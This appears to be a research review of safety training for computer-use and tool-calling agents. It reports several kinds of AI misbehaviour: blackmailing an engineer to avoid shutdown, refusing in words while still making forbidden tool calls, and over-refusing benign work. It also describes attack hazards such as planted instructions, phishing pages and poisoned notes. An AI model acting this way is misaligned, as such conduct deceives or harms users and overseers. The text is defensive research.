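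The tests also add some noise. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), judging a chat model by one answer per prompt gives the wrong safe or unsafe label to 7.6% of prompts. The same error rate on AgentHarm would mislabel about 13 of the 176 harmful tasks, although errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out in the average.

A more reliable experiment on agents would vary the amounts of ordinary and safety data separately and repeat each combination with different random seeds. Testing four amounts of safety data and two amounts of ordinary data, with three seeds per combination, would require 24 training runs, compared with nine in ToolSafety's experiment.

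## Should the examples show the agent refusing or finishing the task safely?

An agent should refuse when the user's goal is harmful or when there is no safe way to reach it. Otherwise, it should avoid the hazard and finish the task. In the most direct comparison, training on 81 refusals prevented far more harm than training on 460 safe completions. But the test could not show whether the agent had learned to recognise danger or only to stop more often.

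The office assistant should refuse in the case of the fake security notice, and finish the task safely in the case of the supplier's quote with the planted instruction. Some benign requests also call for a refusal. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the payroll file to the new accountant, and the only address it can find is in an email from an impostor. The assistant can't do this safely, so it should stop and explain why.

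An agent trained only on refusals may drop the supplier's quote altogether, much as the assistant does in ToolSafety's examples of indirect harm, but training only on safe completions would give the agent no examples of stopping.

### Turning an ordinary task into a hazardous one

*Beyond Task Completion*, by Zeyu Kang and colleagues, presents SCOPE, a method for training agents that look at screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard. SCOPE's data pipeline generates ordinary computer tasks whose outcome a program can check, then adds hazards to some of them.

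Four language models work in sequence to build each ordinary task. The first combines one to three basic operations into an instruction, such as entering a formula in an employee timesheet and showing the result to two decimal places. The second creates the timesheet without doing the requested work. The third writes a program that scores the finished file from 0 to 1. The fourth makes a correct version of the file and several near misses, such as one with the right formula but the wrong number format.

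A task enters the dataset only if the scoring program scores the untouched file 0, the correct version 1, and every near miss below 1. In the timesheet example, two near misses each scored 0.5. When the scores are wrong, the third model rewrites the program, and the pipeline discards the task if two repairs fail. Without this check, a faulty program could let failed attempts into the training data as successes.

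To make a hazardous version, the pipeline changes the task's surroundings but keeps the user's goal and the scoring program. It also adds a detector that looks for a forbidden event after every action. Checking only the final state would miss an agent that typed a password into a fake website and then closed the page. The agent must still be able to finish the task without triggering the detector. SCOPE has five families of hazard:

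| Hazard | What the pipeline adds | Forbidden event | Safe course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | A fake dialog drawn over the screenshot | Clicking inside the dialog | Work in the application underneath |
| Planted text | Text drawn over the screenshot, styled as a system message or instruction | Clicking the text or its target | Carry on with the task |
| Phishing page | A local imitation of the official website, open at the start | Clicking or typing in the page | Enter the official address in the address bar |
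| Stray credentials | Unneeded login details and an unrelated login page | Typing in the login fields or submitting the form | Close or leave the page |
| Poisoned note | Malicious instructions at the end of a note that contains the task | Running the dangerous command | Do only the user's task |

Kang and colleagues write that the agent should ignore or close pop-up dialogs, but the pop-up detector treats any click inside one as a violation. The dialogs exist only in the screenshot, so there is nothing to close. Most people would close a pop-up, but the examples that pass this check can only teach an agent to ignore it.

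### A score for finishing safely

SCOPE scores each attempt at a hazardous task by multiplying two numbers:

$$r = r_c \times r_s$$

Here *r_c* is the scoring program's result, from 0 to 1, and *r_s* is 1 if the agent never triggered the detector and 0 otherwise. An agent that avoids the hazard but completes only half of the timesheet task scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

In one published trajectory, the user asks the agent to read a note and do the task in it. The note says to stop websites from sending notifications in Chrome, but it also contains a malicious command. The agent closes the note without saving it, opens Chrome, selects the right setting and ends the task at step 10. The table compares this attempt with three hypothetical ones.

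| What the agent does | *r_c* | *r_s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the command and changes the setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs the command, then changes the setting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses the whole task | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores the command but never finds the setting | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Refusing scores no better than obeying the malicious command. This scoring works as a filter for choosing demonstrations, because developers want to keep only safe and successful attempts, though it would be a poor way to rank mistakes. The filter can't select refusals of harmful requests, because those requests have no legitimate completion to score. Kang and colleagues therefore selected the refusal trajectories by hand, covering explicitly harmful instructions and cases with no safe way to finish.

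The final dataset has 2,740 trajectories. Of these, 2,199 are ordinary, from 4,344 candidate tasks, 460 are safe completions, from 914 hazardous tasks, and only 81 (3%) are refusals. SCOPE trains on single steps, so if a typical task takes ten steps and a refusal takes one, refusals make up about 0.3% of the training examples.

### OS-BLIND: benign requests in risky settings

Kang and colleagues measured ordinary task success on 361 OSWorld tasks. They measured safety on OS-BLIND, a benchmark described in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). It has 300 handmade tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, all with benign user instructions.

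In 159 of the tasks, the danger is already in the environment, such as a phishing website, a gambling site or a pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm by carrying out the request. One user asks the agent to copy feedback from a file into a student's essay, but the file contains abuse. Another wants help unfreezing an account after a security alert, which is really an attempt to steal the recovery phrase for a cryptocurrency wallet.

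An attack counts as successful only if the agent causes concrete harm, such as by submitting personal information to a phishing page rather than just opening it. GPT-4o judges most tasks using written descriptions of what would be harmful, and it agreed with human experts on 97.6% of 250 tasks attempted by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the 50 pop-up tasks, the result depends on where the agent clicks.

Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if any run caused harm. By this standard, attacks succeeded on 73% of tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 48% with Claude 4.5 Opus, and on more than 90% with most of the other agents. Kang and colleagues instead report the share of tasks without a successful attack, which they call attack avoidance.

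### What each kind of example contributed

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the full dataset for three passes, then repeated the training with different parts of the data. They used the same number of training steps for every mixture in the table.

| Training trajectories | OSWorld success | OS-BLIND attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Ordinary only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
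| Ordinary and safe completions | 53.19% | 13.00% |
| Ordinary and refusals | 48.48% | 67.70% |
| Ordinary and extra refusals in place of safe completions | 43.21% | 66.70% |
| All three kinds | 49.72% | 66.30% |

Almost all of the gain in attack avoidance came from the refusals. Removing the 81 refusals from the full mixture lowered attack avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%, or from about 199 tasks to 39. Removing the 460 safe completions did not meaningfully change this score.

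Kang and colleagues argue that the safe completions also help preserve success on ordinary tasks. Their main evidence is that OSWorld success fell from 49.7% to 43.2% when extra refusals replaced the safe completions. But the mixture with no safe completions and no extra refusals reached 48.5%, almost as high as the full mixture. The simplest reading is that the extra refusals caused the drop. They also didn't improve safety, so 81 refusals already seem to have been enough for this test.

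Safe completions look more useful when the mixture contains no refusals. Adding them to the ordinary trajectories raised OSWorld success by 4.2 points and attack avoidance by 6.3 points. However, each mixture had only one training run, and the OSWorld gain is a difference of 15 tasks, which could be chance.

The paper also combines the two scores into a harmonic mean, an average pulled toward the lower number. The full mixture scores highest in this comparison, at 56.83, but the mixture without safe completions scores 56.50. This difference is too small to favor either one.

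### Did the agent learn to recognise danger or to stop?

An agent can avoid an attack by refusing, by finishing the task safely or by failing before it does any harm. OS-BLIND's attack success rate does not distinguish between these outcomes, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge. An attack avoidance rate of 66.3% could therefore come from good judgment about hazards, frequent stopping or both.

The agent's score on ordinary OSWorld tasks was about the same as after training on ordinary trajectories alone, so it had not simply become incompetent or started refusing everything. By contrast, Ding and colleagues found that MirrorGuard, a system that monitors and corrects an agent's reasoning, reduced successful attacks on OS-BLIND to 16% but refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks.

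The agent may still be overcautious in a narrower way, stopping whenever it sees a login form, a pop-up or a security email, even when there is no danger. OSWorld is unlikely to reveal this because it tests ordinary tasks. Better performance on some tasks could also offset new refusals on others in the average score.

Ding and colleagues report a second measure that would help, the attempted rate. It is the share of tasks that an agent takes on without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. It shows that the Claude models avoided harm mostly by refusing. In the phishing, gambling and illegal-content tasks, each Claude model's attempted rate equals its attack success rate, so every task that a model attempted at least once ended in harm at least once. The open-weight computer-use models never explicitly refused, so they must have avoided a few attacks for other reasons. Some of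 OpenCUA-72B's apparent safety came from hallucinations over several steps. Kang and colleagues do not report an attempted rate for SCOPE.

#### Why so few refusals may have been enough

Some failures in OS-BLIND suggest that a model can recognise danger and still not stop. Claude 4.5 Opus described one page as a sports betting and gambling website, then wrote the trading guide the user wanted. In other tasks, it read out abusive messages before forwarding them. If Qwen3.5-9B also recognises many of these dangers, a few refusals could teach it to stop when it does. This would fit Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned chat models still distinguish harmful requests internally after they stop refusing them. Kang and colleagues similarly propose that the refusals mainly teach the agent when to stop, but they did not examine the model's internal states.

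Other failures need a different kind of example. In the code-injection tasks, both Claude models trusted a project's instructions and ran its setup script without opening it. Nothing looks wrong until the agent reads the script, so an example of refusing at the first step would not help. A useful trajectory would show the agent reading the script, finding the malicious part and deciding whether it can finish the task another way. None of SCOPE's five hazards is of this kind.

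#### Why safe completions did so little

The test explains only part of the weak result. On OS-BLIND, finishing safely counts as much as refusing, and 114 of the 300 tasks involve phishing or pop-ups, two of the hazards in SCOPE's training data. An agent that had learned to handle just these two could have avoided attacks on 38% of the tasks, but the agent trained without refusals avoided them on 13% of all tasks.

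The hazards in the training data may have been too easy. Kang and colleagues report that Qwen3.7-Plus collected the trajectories, and this model avoids attacks on only 5% of OS-BLIND tasks. Yet 50% of the hazardous training tasks produced a usable trajectory, compared with 51% of the ordinary ones. If the same model attempted both, the added hazards rarely hindered it. The two sets went through different filters, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

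Another possible cause is that the examples give no reasons for the agent's actions. The agent's instructions allow only a short description of each action, followed by the action itself. When the agent closes the poisoned note, its description is "Press Ctrl+X to exit nano without saving." It never mentions the malicious command, even in its final message to the user. This makes the example hard for the model to distinguish from an ordinary trajectory in which a note happened to contain irrelevant text. A refusal is much easier to distinguish from ordinary work because the agent ends the task instead of continuing.

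### Tests that count safe completions

Two invented agents show how much the choice of measure matters. Each attempts 100 hazardous tasks that have a safe solution.

| Outcome or measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60 | 5 |
| Finishes safely | 30 | 70 |
| Finishes but causes harm | 10 | 15 |
| Fails without causing harm | 0 | 10 |
| Attack success, all tasks | 10% | 15% |
| Attack success, finished tasks only | 25% | 18% |
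| Safe completion, all tasks | 30% | 70% |

Agent A looks safer by OS-BLIND's measure, although it finishes fewer than half as many tasks safely. It looks less safe if we count only the finished tasks. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of attacks that reach agents through their skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs), reports a rate for finished tasks alongside the usual one. This rate gives an agent no credit for failing by accident, but it also gives none for a justified refusal.

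*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark of attacks in Android apps, leaves out attempts in which the agent was not skilled enough to reach the planted content, since these don't show whether it is safe. For the rest, it reports how often the attack worked and how often the agent completed the original task while resisting the attack.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) is the closest match to SCOPE's aims. It has 45 hazardous tasks based on OSWorld, each of which keeps the user's instruction and changes the environment, but still has a safe solution. It uses only tasks that the paper's agent could complete before the change, so a lack of basic skill should not explain the failures. The hazards are ordinary mistakes, such as overwriting unrelated files or giving too many people access to a document.

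The agent completed 62.2% of these tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. Adding the best guardrail, a separate model that checks each action in advance, reduced unsafe completions to 33.3% but left safe completions at 62.2%. The guardrail stopped two of the 17 unsafe completions and turned neither into a safe one. Measured only by attack success rate, this would have looked like an improvement in safety, even though the user still didn't get the work done.

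A fairer trial of SCOPE's safe completions would run all of its trained models on tasks like these. Kang and colleagues report results only on OSWorld and OS-BLIND, but they could also use their own score, *r*, on hazardous tasks held back from training. Comparing equal amounts of the two kinds of safety data would also help. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes such a comparison for chat models, between two versions of a model that had the same architecture and amount of safety training and differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give a safe answer.

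### How should a refusal be worded?

Many refusals in training data begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Studies of chat models suggest that these phrases contribute to over-refusal, and that models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when they learn to explain what is wrong with a request.

*Refuse without Refusal*, by Minji Kim and Hyounghun Kim, tests the effect of each part of a refusal. They started from models with no previous instruction training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. A language model rewrote the safe responses in several ways, keeping the content as similar as possible. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests in four test sets, two with harmful requests and two with requests that only sound harmful.

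| Safe responses in training | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Stock phrase, then reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Reason, then stock phrase | 2% | 4% | 60% | 54% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Reason only, generic wording | 3% | 2% | 66% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the harmful act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

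A model trained to give a reason after the stock phrase complied with even fewer harmless requests than one trained on the phrase alone. Putting the reason first worked better, and leaving out the phrase worked better still. The model complied with the most harmless requests when the reasons in its training data named the harmful act, for example "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "This kind of behavior is illegal."

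Kim and Kim attribute the difference to superficial cues. A stock phrase is the same whatever the request, so a model can learn to produce it whenever it sees words common in harmful requests. This fits Xue and colleagues' earlier finding that models learn to associate harmless parts of harmful requests with refusing. The order may matter because a model that begins with "I'm sorry" has committed to refusing before it writes anything about the request.

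Better discrimination slightly reduced safety. With reasons that named the harmful act, Mistral-7B complied with 6% and 8% of requests in the two harmful sets, up from 1% and 0% when a stock phrase came before the reason. Across four harder tests, including attempts to trick the model, reasons alone were on average about as safe as the phrase and reason together. The stock phrase alone was the least safe, with Mistral giving harmful answers 27% of the time, compared with 15% for reasons alone.

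*Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result while keeping a standard refusal at the end. The researchers trained 15 models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests. In one version of the data, each refusal followed a short reflection on the request, written by the model itself or by GPT-4.

With GPT-4's reflections, Llama-2-70B complied with 96% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 64% without reflection. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 0% in XSTest and 1% in a second test, and its scores in general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The models' own reflections helped less than GPT-4's. Existing chat models also improved when Si and colleagues just asked them to reason before answering. One Gemma model's compliance with the harmless requests rose from 52% to 68%.

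### Do stated reasons help agents?

None of the agent studies discussed here varies only the wording of refusals. The closest experiment tests whether an agent benefits from a separate safety check before it acts.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents to plan, optionally write safety reasoning in a marked block, and then either call a tool or refuse. An agent refuses by calling a special tool and giving a justification. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and a reward favours the better ones. GPT-4o provided most of the reward by comparing pairs of attempts at the same task.

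They also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B without the safety block. It could still reason while planning, and it had the same refusal tool. The table compares the versions with and without the block on AgentHarm.

| Measure | With safety block | Without safety block |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 87% | 59% |
| Harm score | 9% | 12% |
| Benign tasks refused | 15% | 7% |
| Score on benign tasks attempted | 61% | 42% |

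The safety block made the agent refuse harmful tasks much more often. The harm score changed less because the agent without the block did poorly on the harmful tasks it attempted. The block also seems to have increased over-refusal, whereas reflection reduced it in chat models. But the agent with the block did much better on the benign tasks it attempted, so its overall benign score was still higher, about 52% (0.85 × 61%) versus 39% (0.93 × 42%).

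The apparent increase in over-refusal may be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues trained the version with the block six more times to see how much the results varied. They consider the differences in refusal of harmful tasks and in the quality of benign work reliable, but do not say the same of the difference in benign refusals.

Even a reliable difference would not contradict the chat results, because this experiment tests something else. Both agents could reason before refusing and had to justify a refusal, so neither learned from stock phrases. The trained models also used the block differently. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one on 72% of its turns, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote one on 0.1% and kept its safety reasoning in its ordinary thinking.

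There is some evidence that training on plain refusals can make an agent reluctant to use tools at all. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools even for benign requests after training on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 benign instruction-response pairs. Some other models kept at least 95% of their tool calls on benign requests. Each result comes from one training run, and the paper did not test refusals that include reasons.

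A direct test would take little work because it needs no new tasks. A language model could rewrite each of AgentAlign's 4,956 refusals as a stock phrase, a generic reason and a reason that names the harmful act. Training the same agent on each version and testing it on AgentHarm's benign tasks would show whether the chat results hold for tool use. For the fake security notice, the stock version would be "I can't help with that." The specific version, the only one to identify the deception as the problem, would be "This email would pose as the IT desk to collect people's passwords."

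## Does learning to refuse in words stop the tool call?

Learning to refuse in words sometimes stops the tool call, but the effect varies unpredictably from model to model. In the most direct test, three of seven small models trained on plain chat refusals called a tool less often for harmful requests and kept nearly all their legitimate calls. The other four lost legitimate calls or broke down.

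Chat refusals are plentiful and easy to produce. They don't require simulated tools or a check that an agent could carry out the harmful task, so a developer who could rely on them to prevent harmful tool calls would avoid most of the work that went into AgentAlign and ToolSafety.

### The gap between chat and tool use

Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. AgentAlign (Zhang et al.) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini refused nearly 90% or more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a chat test. On AgentHarm, which tests agents, they refused 9.1% and 18.2%. But the two tests contain different requests, and AgentHarm's may simply be harder to recognise as harmful.

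*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by presenting the same AgentHarm requests in several ways. In one version, the model had no tools and answered in text. In another, it could see the tools but was told to reply in ordinary English. In a third, it was told to call the tool. The table shows how often eight open-weight models refused.

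| Model | No tools | Tools visible, told to reply in English | Told to call the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

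Refusal fell in every model when the tools were visible. The chat results were also a poor predictor of how often a model would refuse with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often without tools, but when told to call the tool, one refused 10% of the requests and the other 78%. The last column probably overstates the gap in normal use, since few deployed agents are told to call a particular tool. The scoring also differed, because a language model judged the chat answers and a program checked for tool calls.

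Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' internal activations still separated harmful from benign requests fairly well when tools were present. But the internal signal of harm had to be much stronger for a model to refuse a tool request than a chat request. This resembles Cao and colleagues' earlier finding that fine-tuned chat models can comply with requests they still identify as harmful. Rodríguez and colleagues did not establish which stage of training creates this difference between tool and chat requests.

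In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how often models made unsafe tool calls for requests they had refused in chat. They wrote 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, each with matching versions for chat and tool use. They used fixed rules to check the tool calls for violations such as skipping a required approval. Qwen3-14B made an unsafe call for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat, Mistral-7B for 29%, Llama-3.1-70B for 23%, Gemma-3-27B for 13% and Command R 7B for 10%.

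Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, so its low figure on harmful requests is less reassuring than it looks. All five results are somewhat uncertain because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions did not.

The problem also affects models that take images as input. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models refused harmful requests less often with tools than without them on three safety benchmarks. Repeating the original request and image just before the final answer partly restored refusal, which suggests that tool results can distract the model from the harmful request that started the task.

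### Refusing and calling the tool anyway

An agent can also refuse in words and make the forbidden call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often this happens in six models at or near the frontier in early 2026. Their scenarios cover six fields, including pharmaceuticals, employment and infrastructure, and most use a jailbreak to seek confidential data. In one, the agent can query a simulated database of patient records. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario with a neutral system prompt, with added safety instructions, and with instructions to call tools before responding. With repetitions and other variations, there were 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 were attempts at misuse.

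A program classified each call as forbidden or allowed. A run counted as a written refusal if the agent's final message declined the request and revealed none of the planted personal data. In the table, the first figure is the share of misuse runs with a forbidden call, and the figure in brackets is the share with both a forbidden call and a written refusal.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety instructions | Told to call tools first |
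|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (2%) | 5% (1%) | 26% (4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% (21%) | 27% (7%) | 84% (28%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% (4%) | 43% (5%) | 76% (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% (4%) | 62% (7%) | 50% (1%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% (8%) | 36% (6%) | 75% (9%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% (7%) | 40% (4%) | 85% (8%) |

The figures in brackets are small for most models partly because those models seldom refused. A better measure is how often a model made a forbidden call in runs where it refused in writing, compared with its other runs. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. The published totals imply a rate of about 87% in its other runs, so a refusal was almost worthless as a sign that it hadn't made the call. Claude's rate was 7% in runs with a refusal and roughly half in the others, so its refusals were a useful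 signal but not a guarantee.

In some runs, the models' words contradicted their actions. In one, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak, wrote that it should not help bypass security, and then tried to read four production passwords and keys. It justified this by saying that the tools' own access controls would decide whether to allow it. In some GPT-5.2 runs, the model replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its written answer but put the real values in the tool call.

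These results are harder to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message written after all the tool calls had finished. An agent that fetched the patient records, saw what they were and declined to pass them on would count as having both refused and acted. They argue that the query is already a violation, which is reasonable for confidential records, but it is a less serious failure than exporting the records while claiming to refuse.

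*Before Retrieval Begins*, by Aditya Nawal, Manit Baser and Mohan Gurusamy, avoids this ambiguity by looking for refusals in the same turn as the call, before any result comes back. It tests seven open-weight models of 3 to 12 billion parameters with one tool, which fetches the text of a web page. Each of 296 requests gives the model a web address and asks it to use the page for something harmful. A benign version of each request asks for a summary of the same page.

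The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made for harmful requests. The rate ranged from zero for Mistral-7B, which made only 23 such calls, to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B. After Mistral-Nemo had read the page, 86.8% of its answers were harmful, so at least a third of its calls must have come with a refusal and still ended in a harmful answer.

### A training test with plain-text refusals

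Nawal and colleagues then tested whether more training in written refusal would reduce the calls. They fine-tuned each model on 160 chat examples. Half paired a harmful request with one of eight short refusals, each used ten times, and the rest paired a benign instruction with an answer from GPT-4o. The data contained no tool descriptions, calls or results, and none of its 80 harmful requests appeared in the test. Training used a memory-saving variant of LoRA and ran for three passes over the data, or about 60 weight updates.

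| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before → after | Benign requests that led to a call, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
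| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0% | 95.3% → 0% |

The training worked on the first three models. The rate of harmful calls fell by 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.8 for Hermes-3 and 61.5 for Mistral-Nemo, and all three still made at least 94.9% of the benign calls. The training data contained no tools, so something the models learned from chat must have carried over to the decision to call one. Even the best of the three fetched the page for more than a quarter of the harmful requests.

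The training reduced harmful calls by Llama-3.1-8B only slightly more than prompting did. In a separate test, a safety warning combined with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls had lowered the model's rate of harmful calls by 16.2 points. Hermes-3 is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, yet the training reduced its harmful calls by almost three times as much, so the original model family doesn't reliably predict how well chat refusals will transfer to tool calls.

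The other four failed in different ways:

- Llama-3.2-3B made far fewer harmful calls but also lost about a fifth of its benign ones.
- Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating the tokens that make up a tool call. Its rate of 99% therefore reflects a malfunction and can't show whether it had become more willing to help with harm.
- Granite-3.1-8B stopped calling the tool altogether, although it had called it for every benign request before training.
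- Mistral-7B also stopped altogether. It had been reluctant to use the tool from the start, calling it for only a third of a second set of benign requests, which concerned the same sensitive topics as the harmful ones.

A score based only on harmful calls would rank Granite and Mistral-7B as the safest models, even though they had only stopped using the tool. Qwen2.5's failure seems to come from this recipe rather than an inability to learn refusal, because the same model learned to refuse most harmful tasks but few benign ones when trained on AgentAlign. That dataset includes tools, but it is also more than 100 times larger.

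#### Why the results vary so much

In each original model, Nawal and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated refusals from compliant answers in chat. They then pushed the activations along that direction while the model decided whether to call the tool. Compared with a push in a random direction, this lowered the rate of harmful calls by 71.4 points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the three models in which training worked, and its effects ranked in the same order. In Qwen2.5, the push raised the rate by 11.9 points.

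If this pattern held up, a developer could test a model before training to see whether chat refusals would help. But four models are too few to establish the pattern, and one of them malfunctioned after training. The test was also uninformative for the remaining three models, because either even a random push changed their behaviour too much or they made too few tool calls to begin with.

The repeated refusals may explain why some models stopped using the tool, much as stock phrases made chat models overcautious in Kim and Kim's experiments. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a similar problem with public tool-use data containing stock responses that decline tasks the assistant has no means to do. Training on this data cut a small model's accuracy on part of BFCL from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its scores on tests resembling the training data looked perfect. Those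 responses concern missing abilities rather than harm, but the loss of ordinary tool calls is much the same.

Another possible cause is that the tendency to refuse mainly affects whether a model acts at all. Gupta, Saha and colleagues strengthened the internal refusal signal during tool use. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, strengthening it enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones. The same version of Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool after Nawal and colleagues' training.

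#### How much the test can support

The test shows that chat refusals can reduce harmful tool calls, but not that they do so reliably. Each result comes from one training run with one random seed. In Cao and colleagues' chat experiments, results differed between seeds by up to 26 points. The drops in Hermes-3 and Mistral-Nemo are well above that, but Llama-3.1-8B's is not. Some of the failures might also disappear with another seed or a lower learning rate.

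The tool only reads a page that the user has already chosen. An agent that sends emails or moves money has to fill in details such as recipients and amounts, and its calls can do harm directly. Larger models may also respond differently. Benign requests for a summary are an easy test of over-refusal. The second set of benign requests would be a better test after training, because it pairs sensitive topics with legitimate aims such as education and fact-checking. Before training, six of the seven models called the tool for at least 99.7% of those requests.

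### Chat data that explains the decision

Developers at Anthropic have had more success with a different kind of chat data, after an earlier failure that Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why*. The alignment data for the Claude 4 models was nearly all ordinary chat without tools. Such data had been enough for chat assistants, but some of these models behaved badly as agents in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was how little of the safety training involved tool use.

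They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime. The average rate fell only from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 examples in which an agent faced a similar temptation and did not give in. A chat dataset with a tenth as many tokens lowered the rate to about 1%, although the data contained no agents making decisions of their own. In this dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer.

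The quality of the answers accounted for most of the difference. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Kutasov and colleagues believe the data works because it teaches the reasons for a decision as well as the decision. The eight stock refusals in Nawal and colleagues' test contain very little explanation, which may be one reason they transferred so unevenly.

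But Kutasov and colleagues tested whether an agent would misbehave on its own initiative, while Nawal and colleagues tested whether it would help a user do harm. Claude Sonnet 4 is also much more capable than any of the seven models. The Anthropic result shows that chat data can change what an agent does, but it doesn't show that training on thoughtful advice would stop the office assistant from sending a fake security notice.

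### Adding tools to chat refusals

Chat refusals could even backfire when a developer mixes them into ordinary agent data. In the combined data, every example with tools ends in a completed task and every refusal comes from a conversation without tools, so a model could lower its loss by treating the presence of tools as a cue to comply. The office assistant might refuse to write the fake security notice in chat but send it when it has an email tool. This is an inference from the training objective. Nawal and colleagues' data could not show this problem because none of it contained tools.

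A model may also have little left to learn from many chat refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of AgentHarm's requests in chat but only 10% when told to call the tool. If we treat these rates as the probability of refusing, the choice to refuse adds about 0.06 to the loss in chat and 2.3 with the tool. A chat example would then mostly train the wording of the refusal, while an example with tools would train the decision to refuse, which the model usually gets wrong.

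An easy remedy is to add tool descriptions to existing chat refusals. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar in reinforcement learning. They kept the harmful chat requests unchanged but added tools that were useless for those requests and varied the system prompts more. Claude then improved somewhat faster on the misbehaviour tests. They changed the tools and the prompts together, so it is unclear how much the tools alone contributed.

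Nawal and colleagues call for comparing three kinds of training on equal budgets: written refusals alone, supervision of the tool call alone, and both together. AgentAlign's 4,956 refusals would suit this test. One version could remove the tool descriptions, a second could keep the descriptions but train only the decision not to call a tool, and a third could keep both the descriptions and the written refusal. All three would use the same benign trajectories and the same number of updates, with several seeds each. If the first version matched the third on AgentHarm without losing benign tool calls, developers could safely use the chat refusals they already have.

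## Do the refusals carry over to unseen tools, harms and situations?

Agents that learn to refuse openly harmful requests usually keep refusing them when the tools, language or wording change. Their refusals carry over less reliably when the harm takes a form missing from the training data, such as a harmful tool result or a request with an unstated danger. No published experiment seems to have properly tested whether refusals carry over to new categories of harm.

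Models trained on ToolSafety have undergone the widest range of tests, each of which mixed new and familiar elements.

| Test | New to the models | Already in ToolSafety |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The names of AgentHarm's 75 tools | Similar tools for about 65 of them |
| New harms | The individual tasks | Many of the same categories, including terrorism and copyright |
| Harm partway through a task | The particular tasks and harmful texts | 4,311 examples with a harmful result after several steps |
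| Planted instructions | The particular attacks | 224 prompt-injection examples |
| Other languages | Harmful requests in Chinese, Spanish, German and French | Similar requests in English |
| Jailbreaks | The jailbreak wording | Similar requests in plain wording |

### Harm that appears partway through a task

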